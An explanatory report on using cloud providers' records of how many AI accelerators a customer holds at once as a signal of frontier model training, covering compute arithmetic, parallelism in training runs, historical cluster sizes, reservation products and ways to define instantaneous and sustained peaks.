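# Peak concurrent accelerator capacity as a signal of frontier AI training

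## What is peak concurrent capacity, and why would a cloud provider track it?

Peak concurrent capacity is the largest amount of AI computing hardware that one customer of a cloud service holds at any one time. Cloud companies rent out specialised chips by the hour and can calculate this figure from their own rental records. It is useful because training the most capable AI models has usually involved running tens of thousands of closely connected chips at once for weeks or months, while most other computing can be spread over more time or more places. A customer that rents a very large block of connected chips may therefore be training such a model or preparing to. Governments that want to know about these projects, and cloud companies that have to check the customers behind them, could treat a high peak as a warning sign.

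The obvious alternative to peak concurrent capacity is a running total of all the computing a customer has used. Comparing the two requires a few terms from data-centre engineering.

### The hardware and the work it does

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips differ considerably in speed, so simply counting them can mislead. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used GPU) that would have the same combined peak computing rate.

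A node is a single computer with its own memory and storage, and usually several accelerators. A cluster is a set of nodes networked so that they can work on one job. A data centre may house several clusters, along with a lot of equipment unrelated to AI.

The interconnect is the cabling and switching that carries data between chips, within and between nodes. Chips that share a job have to exchange results as they work, so ten thousand chips with slow links may be close to useless for one large job, even if they can run ten thousand small jobs well. An interconnect domain is a group of chips that can exchange data at or above a stated speed.

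During training, a model learns from data as software repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. A training run is one continuous effort to produce one model's parameters. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service produces a great many. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, estimates that inference over a widely used model's lifetime can take up to several orders of magnitude more computing than its training. But each answer needs only one copy of the model, and the operator can run copies on separate machines.

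### Quantity and rate

"Compute" can refer to an amount of computation or to the rate at which it is done, and the abbreviations for the two are nearly identical. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication, and the total computation in a training run is counted in FLOP. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. The law-journal article likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

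The two connect through time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what cloud companies could do to help regulate AI, call the result a customer's compute budget:

compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time held (seconds)

Providers mostly bill in chip-hours (one chip for one hour), which, like FLOP, measure an amount of computing. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, a provider needs only the type of chip and a guess at utilisation, the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

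Very different rentals can provide the same compute budget, because the budget depends on the number of chips multiplied by how long they run. For example, two imaginary customers would have about the same budget if Customer A held 16,384 H100s for 68 days and Customer B held about 3,050 for a full year. The figures below assume a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the H100's approximate rating for 16-bit arithmetic, and a utilisation of 34%, a value Heim and colleagues use in one of their examples.

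| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held at once | 16,384 | 3,050 |
| Time held | 68 days | 365 days |
| Chip-hours | 26.7 million | 26.7 million |
| Total compute | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Peak capacity | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Customers A and B would look the same on a yearly statement of chip-hours, but their peaks differ by a factor of more than five. Customer A's pattern of use is consistent with a large training run. Customer B might be training one model slowly, training dozens of small ones, or not training at all and instead answering questions from an app's users.

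Suppose a third customer, C, takes 16,384 H100s for a single day, perhaps to test software at scale. C's peak equals A's, but C has used only about 393,000 chip-hours, one sixty-eighth of A's total. A stricter measure, the sustained peak, helps separate the two cases. It is the largest capacity a customer holds without a break for a stated length of time, such as two weeks. Under that definition, A's and B's figures stay the same, and C's one-day block is not counted.

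The running total also has a name, cumulative usage: all the compute a customer has consumed over some period, in FLOP or in chip-hours.

### Why providers check their customers at all

Customer due diligence means finding out who a customer is and what the service is for, and checking more carefully where the risk is higher. Banks have done it for decades under anti-money-laundering laws. The case for asking the same of compute providers, the companies that rent out accelerators, rests on their position in the supply chain. Few AI developers can afford to build and run large data centres, so many rent, and a small number of providers serve a large part of the field. A provider also keeps control of its hardware and can end a rental at any moment, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip once it has been shipped abroad.

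Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for this scheme when US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. They worried that US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. They were also concerned about safety, at home as much as abroad. A sufficiently capable model might help someone carry out cyberattacks or design a biological weapon, and a government would want to know about such a model before it was finished. Most frontier development happens inside private companies, which largely report on themselves, and a cloud provider's records would let officials check those reports.

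The US has since extended its export controls to some remote access to computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sharply narrowed that position. Supplying a significant volume of computing power from advanced US chips to companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted places, now generally requires a licence, even when the data centre is in a third country. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls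 them. BIS argues that remote access at this scale is enough to train and run models that could support weapons development or cyber-espionage. The rule covers foreign customers of concern, whereas Egan and Heim's wider scheme would have providers check any customer working at the frontier, including American ones.

Egan and Heim borrow most of the check from banking. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the identities of the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company). It would verify these against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and keep watching for use that does not fit the answer. If the customer sublets its capacity, the provider would also look into the subtenants. BIS guidance on advanced chips already treats it as a red flag when a cloud company cannot affirm that its own users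 are not headquartered in China.

The stated purpose is the weak point because a customer can write anything on a form. A provider normally cannot look at a customer's code or data to check, and some providers sell services designed to make looking impossible. A provider can compare the declared use with the customer's known line of business, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as low in effectiveness. Whatever purpose a company declares, it needs the chips to train a large model. The paper gives a higher rating, medium, to audits of how much computing capacity cloud providers have supplied to their customers.

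### The need for a cheap first filter

Checks of this depth are expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite, and for high-risk clients the work can extend to commissioning intelligence reports. No provider could do this for everyone who rents a GPU, including students, hospitals, film studios and government agencies. Nearly all of these customers are irrelevant to the purpose of the checks. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year, according to an estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

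The group is so small because training at this scale takes so much hardware. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That looks somewhat high, since a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and their own utilisation figure of 34% give about 38,000. On either figure, a provider would have few customers with that much hardware.

Frontier training is also so rare that a test with a small error rate would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose four of a provider's 20,000 accelerator customers are training frontier models, and the provider's software for classifying workloads from chip activity wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent companies to catch four. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high for real use, because a false alarm could mean reporting a blameless customer to a regulator. A provider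 can first rule out customers too small to matter, then use the software and human investigators only on the short list that remains.

Such a filter has to use information the provider already holds, without inspecting anyone's code or data. It should also work early enough for the check to happen before the training run ends. It only needs to identify customers for further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold this way, and a customer does nothing wrong by crossing one. The same filter can apply to a technology company that trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would count that company as its own customer, so that companies can't avoid the check by keeping the work in-house.

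Two measures meet these conditions, at least in theory. Egan and Heim propose the first, cumulative usage. The provider converts the chip-hours on a customer's bill into FLOP, keeps a running total, and starts identity checks as the total nears a set level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version with warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. The second is peak concurrent capacity. Heim and colleagues say the simplest way to guess what a customer intends to do is to look at the hardware the customer has requested. Writing about conditions in 2024, they judged that a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network made large-scale training a much more likely purpose.

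Lawmakers have set thresholds on both capacity and usage, and the new BIS rule uses capacity, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A provider could compute both numbers from much the same records, and Heim and colleagues advise estimating both. But whoever designs a scheme still has to choose which number triggers the checks, and that choice can change who gets checked. A capacity threshold of 10,000 H100s would catch Customer A but not Customer B, while a usage threshold of 20 million chip-hours in a year would catch both. Whether B should be checked depends on what it is doing with its chips, which neither number measures. It is still unclear which of the two more reliably separates dangerous training runs from other uses of accelerators.

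## Why does frontier training need many connected chips at once?

A frontier training run involves so much arithmetic that only thousands of chips working at the same time can finish it before the result is out of date. Software divides the model among the chips in a way that requires them to exchange results every few seconds, and many times a second for some parts of the work, so they need fast links.

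### The minimum number of chips

Rearranging the formula for a customer's compute budget gives the number of chips that a run of a known size requires:

N = C / (p × u × T)

Here C is the run's total compute in FLOP, p is one chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, u is utilisation, and T is the longest time worth spending on the run, in seconds.

An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A large run can realistically use 40% of that peak. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40%, a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s.

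The table applies the formula to that run and to two real models. Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B around a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Total compute | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12,400 | 4,100 |
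| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 10,800 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 163,000 | 54,000 |

The formula also works backwards. If a developer can hold at most N connected chips, the largest run it can complete is:

C_max = N × p × u × T

A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days or 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 270 days. A cap on connected capacity therefore also caps the size of a training run, as long as there is some limit to how long a developer will train.

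Whoever sets such a cap has to choose values for p and u, and the choice of p is not obvious. An H100's peak roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). The same chips could then support a run twice as large, but in practice the gain can be much smaller. Meta got 390 trillion operations per second from each GPU when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth with 8-bit arithmetic, slightly less than the 400 trillion it got for Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit arithmetic.

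### Why developers do not train for years

Tripling the duration of a training run cuts the number of chips it needs by two thirds, so a patient developer could in principle train a very large model on a modest cluster. The main reason not to is that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, would overtake that developer.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a model. A developer wants to get as much computation as possible by a fixed deadline and has to decide when to start. An early start leaves more time for training. A later start lets the developer buy better chips for the same money. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year, a run that lasts L years and ends on the deadline gets an amount of compute proportional to:

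L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Faster progress means a shorter best run.

With g at 0.28, the team's 2022 estimate for improvements in chips alone, the best length is about 3.6 years. Adding improvements in algorithms (0.54), which let a later run get the same result with less compute, shortens it to 1.2 years. Developers' budgets were growing faster still (1.03), and for a developer that also waits for a bigger budget, the best length is only about six and a half months. In May 2026 the team added a case in which the developer installs new chips during the run but keeps the algorithms it started with, and found a best length of 10.2 months.

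These limits are soft. In this model, doubling the optimal run length reduces the final effective compute by only 26%, but tripling it causes a 59% reduction.

Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, which makes the longest worthwhile training run 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Actual runs have mostly been shorter. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). But durations have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which the trend would reach around 2029. Once runs reach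 their maximum length, developers could increase compute only as fast as they added hardware. Frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but it would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if run lengths had stayed constant.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with the lengths of past training runs. The runs fell within all of the model's limits except the shortest, but they did not support its account of how researchers choose a duration. An Epoch AI staff member agreed in a reply that other considerations matter too, but maintained that the argument still gives a "compelling upper bound". Only the upper bound matters for a cap on capacity, and it applies only to developers who want to be at the frontier when they finish. A developer content with a model a year or two behind has much less reason to hurry.

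A cap on a developer's capacity in FLOP/s would also change the best length for a training run. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would no longer let the developer train faster, so better algorithms would be the only reason to wait. If algorithms improve threefold a year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is about 11 months. If they improve only twofold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the best length is about 17 months, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator that sets its cap by assuming a 90-day run could therefore underestimate the compute used by a factor of nearly six.

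Cloud customers, by contrast, have a reason to train for less time. Rental prices fall over time and customers can stop paying when the run ends, so Sevilla and colleagues expect them to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more chips. They add that this works only when the run needs a small part of the provider's capacity. A frontier run may need a large part, and the customer then has to use whatever chips are available for as long as the run takes. For smaller runs, renting should produce higher and shorter peaks than owning.

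### What the chips send one another

Training proceeds in steps, each using a batch of text split into tokens (words or parts of words). In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts the next token at each position. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, which has one number for each parameter and shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error. The software then updates the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

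A developer therefore can't start step 2 until step 1 is over. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly a million consecutive steps. However, engineers can divide the work within each step in four main ways.

Data parallelism divides the batch among groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model and processes its share of the text. The copies compute different gradients, so the groups sum these gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This takes only one exchange per step, but the exchange covers every parameter. Each chip has to receive about two numbers for every one combined, because partial sums have to travel between chips and the finished total has to come back.

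Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide each copy as well. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB. Tensor parallelism splits individual tables of parameters, so several chips each do part of the same multiplication. Each chip gets a partial answer, and the chips have to add these together before the calculation can continue. This happens in every layer, in both passes, which makes tensor parallelism the most demanding of the four for a model like Llama.

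Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, as on an assembly line. Each group runs a token through its layers, then sends the intermediate results (16,384 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 405B) to the next group. In the backward pass, the groups send the same amount of data in the other direction. These messages are comparatively small, but the groups spend time waiting for work to reach them. Engineers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into pieces and feeding them in one by one. With 16 groups, 16 pieces and the simplest schedule, each group would still be idle 48% of the time. Better schedules reduce this idle time, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe one that eliminates it but uses more memory.

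Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses a small part of the network. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes one such model, MAI-Base-1, which has 512 "experts" in every second layer and sends each token to eight of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the token's data has to travel to the right chips and back at each of these layers, in both the forward and backward passes. To reduce this traffic, Microsoft AI compresses the data before sending it.

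Large runs combine these methods and fit them to the network. Each of Meta's servers held eight H100s joined by very fast links, and Meta kept tensor parallelism inside the server. Data parallelism tolerates delay best because chips can send part of the gradient while still calculating the rest, so Meta used it across the whole cluster.

### A worked example

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B can be used to show how much link speed matters. At full scale, the run used 16,384 H100s, divided among 128 copies of the model. Each copy took up 128 chips, arranged in 16 pipeline groups of eight. Each training step processed about 16 million tokens.

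Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore required:

6 × 405 billion × 16 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Meta achieved 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s across the cluster, so a step took about 6 seconds.

At the end of each step, the 128 copies had to combine their gradients. Each chip was responsible for 1/128 of the model, or about 3.2 billion parameters. The gradients for those parameters take up 6.3 GB at two bytes each, and combining them requires the chip to receive about twice that much data, or 12.7 GB. Meta's network ran at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) per chip, or 50 GB per second, so the exchange would take about 0.25 seconds. That adds little to a 6-second step, even if none of the exchange overlaps with the calculation.

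Over links of 1 Gbit/s, the speed of a fast home internet connection, the same exchange would take about 100 seconds, and the chips would spend most of each step waiting. Utilisation would drop from 40% to about 2%, so a run that needs 67 days of computing would take more than three years. With slow links, the developer would finish too late even with 16,384 chips.

The real run was more complicated than this example. Meta exchanged gradients as 32-bit numbers, which increased the volume of data. The 16,384 chips also did not all have equally fast connections to one another, even though the cluster was built for this purpose. Chips could communicate at full speed within "pods" of 3,072, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every chip to use them at full speed at once. Meta therefore arranged the work to keep traffic between pods low.

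Tensor parallelism moves much more data than the gradient exchange. With Llama's dimensions, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about 118 GB per chip per step, nine times as much. The links inside a server, at 450 GB per second in each direction, can deliver that in about a quarter of a second. Meta's wider network would have taken 2.4 seconds, and a 1 Gbit/s link about 16 minutes.

In this example, one copy of the model on 128 chips would have met the memory requirement, but training on those chips alone would have taken more than 23 years. Meta added the other 127 copies to save time.

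All of the chips also have to work together at the same time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a training cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, notes that a single slow server delays the entire job, because no copy of the model can start the next step until it has the gradients from all the others. A provider therefore sees a training customer take a large block of chips and keep it, whereas a customer with thousands of small, independent jobs can take chips as they become free.

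### How many chips real runs have used

The public record is patchy because developers publish less about their training than they used to. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, traces growth from 800 GPUs for a Google research model in 2016 to 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. Google trained Gemini Ultra on more chips than that but did not give a precise number. In 2025, Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs for Llama 4 Behemoth. The performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

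GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took several times as many. OpenAI said the training run was its largest up to then and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for what follows, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

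A chip count gives a rate of computing, so calculating total compute also requires a duration. At the speed of an H100, 100,000 chips would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and Blackwell chips are faster. The headline number also does not show how OpenAI divided the GPUs between the stages of training, some of which, such as reinforcement learning, can work with slower links. A run can also span several clusters, as those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did, according to Epoch AI.

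Some good models need far fewer chips. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 from scratch on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and describes the finished model, MAI-Thinking-1, as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. The model uses 35 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. If a regulator set a capacity threshold with Astra in mind, it would be far too high to detect this run.

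MAI-Base-1 also shows that N is only a minimum. About 2,300 H100s could do the same work in 90 days. Microsoft AI used more than three times as many chips, and faster ones, presumably because it wanted the model sooner. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, 8,000 chips would finish in less than four weeks. When developers spend more to finish sooner, their peak capacity is higher than the formula requires, which makes the run easier to notice, though for a shorter time.

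### How many chips can usefully join one run

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Lee calculates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta had enough capacity in late 2025 for 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, but a single run of that size might not be able to use the entire site and finish in a day and a half.

Batch size limits how many copies of the model a developer can usefully add. Each copy needs its own share of the text, so a developer that adds copies has to enlarge the batch or give each copy less to do. Larger batches help at first because they give a more accurate gradient. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy helps little and the additional chips are mostly wasted. Smaller shares lower efficiency because each chip has less arithmetic to do but still has to exchange gradients of the same size. For example, when Meta went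 from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell slightly, from 43% to 41%.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how far a training run can be spread across chips. For a run of a given size, their program tries all the ways of dividing the work and finds the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. With H100s in servers of eight, and a standard high-speed network between the servers, utilisation stays above 80% of what a single chip can sustain until runs reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The bottleneck at this stage is bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second. If every chip in the cluster had the kind of link that H100s have inside a server, the first threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

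A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before any result can arrive. Each training step has to go through the model's layers in order and then back again. The paper assumes a model with 100 blocks of layers, four multiplications in a row for each block, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. With these assumptions, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Larger models need more training data and therefore more steps, and at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP the steps no longer fit into three months, however many chips are used.

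Both limits are far above current practice. A 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation and would be 40 times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 40-fold increase would take a little over two years. Until then, data movement gives developers no strong reason to stop building bigger connected clusters, and the peaks that providers see could keep rising with the size of the runs.

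The estimates could be too high or too low. The simulation assumes that chips never fail, but failures are routine in large clusters, so its results are too optimistic. The bigger unknown is how quickly the critical batch size grows as models get larger. The paper's main estimate assumes that it grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. Other researchers have found something closer to the cube root, which would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Data movement would then no longer limit any run a developer could afford. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher figure rather optimistic.

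## How can a provider measure the number of chips a customer holds at once?

A provider can count a customer's chips from its existing business records, but it first has to decide what "holding" a chip means. A customer might have 50,000 chips under contract, 20,000 reserved for this month, 16,000 in machines it has started, and 15,000 doing arithmetic at this moment, and each of those numbers comes from a different record.

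| Count | Record | When the provider learns it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | Sales contract | Months or years before delivery | The chips may arrive late or not at all |
| Reserved | Reservation system | Minutes to months before use | Customers can run fewer chips than they reserved, or more |
| Allocated to running machines | Billing log | Within seconds or minutes | A running machine may be doing nothing |
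| Busy | Telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) | Almost at once, if the provider has access | Chips that are waiting for data look unused |

Heim and colleagues compared how easily customers could falsify the different kinds of data that providers collect. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing data, which includes the hardware they requested and their hours of use. They can fake some identifying details. They can also disguise power use, network traffic and chip activity by changing how their software runs, though this would probably slow the software down. Counts of reserved and allocated chips are the safest to rely on, because the provider itself sets the machines aside and charges for them.

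### Contracts and reservations

Contracts are the earliest sign of how many chips a customer will hold at once. In October 2025, Oracle started taking orders for clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs, which it planned to make available in the second half of 2026 (Oracle, 2025).

Contracted chips may not exist yet. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, had contracted for 2.9 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power by the third quarter of 2025 but was using only 0.59 GW, according to its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the company was using about 1.5 GW by the end of June 2026, so at least 1.4 GW of the earlier total was still not running. These figures cover the whole company, not one customer, but they show that contracted capacity can greatly exceed working capacity.

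The names of cloud products can also cause mistakes. Microsoft's "reserved instances" are a discount for committing to one or three years. Despite the name, they don't guarantee that hardware will be available, as Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* explains. The product that sets machines aside for a customer is called an on-demand capacity reservation.

A true reservation gives a customer a stated number of machines between stated dates. Cloud companies let customers book small reservations online and negotiate large ones in person. The limits below come from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), in *Capacity Blocks for ML*, *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* and *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026), and from Google Cloud, in *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode* and *Reserve capacity through your account team*.

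| Product | Largest size | Duration | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 64 machines per block, 256 per organisation on any date | 1 to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days | 30 minutes to 8 weeks |
| AWS future-dated reservations | Customer specifies | Customer specifies | Up to 120 days |
| Google Cloud, booked online | 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPUs per request | 1 to 90 days | At least 87 hours for GPUs, 6 hours for TPUs |
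| Google Cloud, through the account team | No published limit | Agreed dates, possibly for years | Negotiated |

The AWS limit of 256 machines, with eight GPUs each, comes to 2,048 GPUs. If those were H100s running at 40% utilisation, and close enough together to work as one cluster, they could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 182 days. That is a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and nearly twice the estimate for MAI-Base-1. Online booking has become more useful for training since early 2024, when the longest block was 14 days, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024).

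A customer that wants tens of thousands of chips has to contact the provider. Google Cloud asks for the type and number of machines, the zone, and the start and end dates, and it places the machines physically close together. CoreWeave asks for similar details when a customer requests more capacity, and also asks whether the work is training, inference or batch processing. The provider therefore knows, before the machines start, how high the peak could be and what the customer says the machines are for.

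Customers may not use everything they reserve. CoreWeave sells a "Flex Reservation", in which the customer agrees to a maximum number of chips and pays a low rate to keep them available, plus a further charge for the machines it runs. Such a customer might use its full allowance only a few days a month. AWS customers can now cancel a future-dated reservation, sometimes for a fee, so a large booking may never be used.

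Customers can also run more machines than they have reserved. Microsoft allows this if it has room, according to its *Overallocate capacity reservation*. Other customers make no reservation and start machines when they need them. A provider that looked only at its reservation system would miss the unreserved machines in both cases.

### Running machines and busy chips

When a customer starts a machine, the provider allocates the chips in it to that customer and begins charging. Providers track this usage at short intervals. AWS bills reservations by the second, according to its *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, and CoreWeave assigns usage to the customer's plans every 30 seconds. AWS's *Monitor Capacity Reservations usage with CloudWatch metrics* describes a report, updated every five minutes, that shows how many reserved machines are in use and how many are free.

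A provider can combine the reserved and allocated counts into one:

chips held = chips in running machines + reserved chips not in use

AWS already bills the used and unused parts of a reservation separately. If a customer reserves 20 machines and runs 15 of them, the bill shows 15 active machines and five unused ones, for a total of 20 held. Adding the 20 reserved machines to the 15 running ones would incorrectly give 35, because it counts the running machines twice. The total also has to include machines outside any reservation, such as spot machines, which are spare capacity that providers sell cheaply and can take back.

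Idle reserved chips belong in this count because the customer can use them at any moment. A count of busy chips, which leaves them out, is better for estimating how much computation the customer has done.

A provider needs readings from the hardware to tell which chips are busy. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) listed the monitoring they expect a good provider to offer. It includes how often each chip's processing units and matrix-multiplication circuits are active, as well as power draw and network traffic. Engineers can estimate a chip's actual FLOP/s from the activity of its matrix-multiplication circuits.

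A count of busy chips often understates the peak number a customer holds. Chips in a training run regularly wait for data, and after a hardware failure the whole cluster may stop until engineers restart the job, but the customer still holds every chip. The count can also overstate progress, because some of the arithmetic may be unrelated to the job the provider is interested in.

"Usage" in a cloud company's documents doesn't necessarily mean that chips are busy. AWS sends an alert when a customer uses less than 20% of a reservation, according to its *Monitor Capacity Reservation underutilization*. AWS's usage reports count running machines, so a reservation could show 100% usage while every chip sat idle.

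### Instantaneous and sustained peaks

Once a provider has settled on a definition, it can plot the number of chips a customer holds over time. Call this n(t), the number held at time t. The instantaneous peak is the highest point on the graph:

P = max n(t), over all times t

The sustained peak also needs a window of length w, such as seven days:

S(w) = max over all t of [ min n(s), for s from t to t + w ]

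A provider can calculate the seven-day sustained peak by finding the smallest number of chips the customer held during every possible seven-day stretch, then taking the largest of those numbers.

Suppose a customer holds 4,096 chips for 30 days, except for six hours when it bursts to 20,000. Without the burst, the customer would use 4,096 × 720 = 2,949,120 chip-hours. The burst adds 15,904 chips for six hours, or 95,424 chip-hours.

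| | Without the burst | With the burst | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,949,120 | 3,044,544 | 3.2% more |
| Instantaneous peak | 4,096 | 20,000 | 4.9 times as high |
| Seven-day sustained peak | 4,096 | 4,096 | None |

Six hours is far too short for a frontier training run. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would complete about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, less than half a percent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An alarm based on the instantaneous peak would go off anyway. It might still be worth asking the customer about the burst, in case it was a test for a longer run.

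A longer window screens out more short jobs but delays detection. A provider that counts running machines can't confirm a seven-day peak until seven days have passed. Reservations include an end date, so if a customer books 20,000 chips for ten weeks, the provider can calculate the sustained peak before the booking starts.

The strict formula resets the count after a single short gap. AWS starts shutting down a customer's machines at 11:00 UTC on the last day of a Capacity Block, half an hour before the block ends. If a customer books several blocks in a row instead of extending the first one, its count of running machines will fall to zero between them. A months-long training run could then look like a series of shorter jobs.

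A provider can fix this by requiring the customer to hold the chips for most of the window instead of all of it. If the requirement is 95%, gaps totalling up to 8.4 hours in a week would not matter. But a customer could stay under the threshold by giving up most of its chips for nine hours every week, losing only about 5% of its training time. At 80%, it would have to give them up for more than 33 hours a week, and might not get them back when chips are scarce. Even at 80%, the six-hour burst would not count.

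The result also depends on whether n(t) includes idle reserved chips. If the customer in the example had bought a Flex Reservation for 20,000 chips, it would have held them all month, so its seven-day sustained peak would be 20,000. Counting only running machines would still give 4,096. A provider has good reason to record both numbers, because the first shows how many chips the customer could have used and the second is closer to how many it did use.

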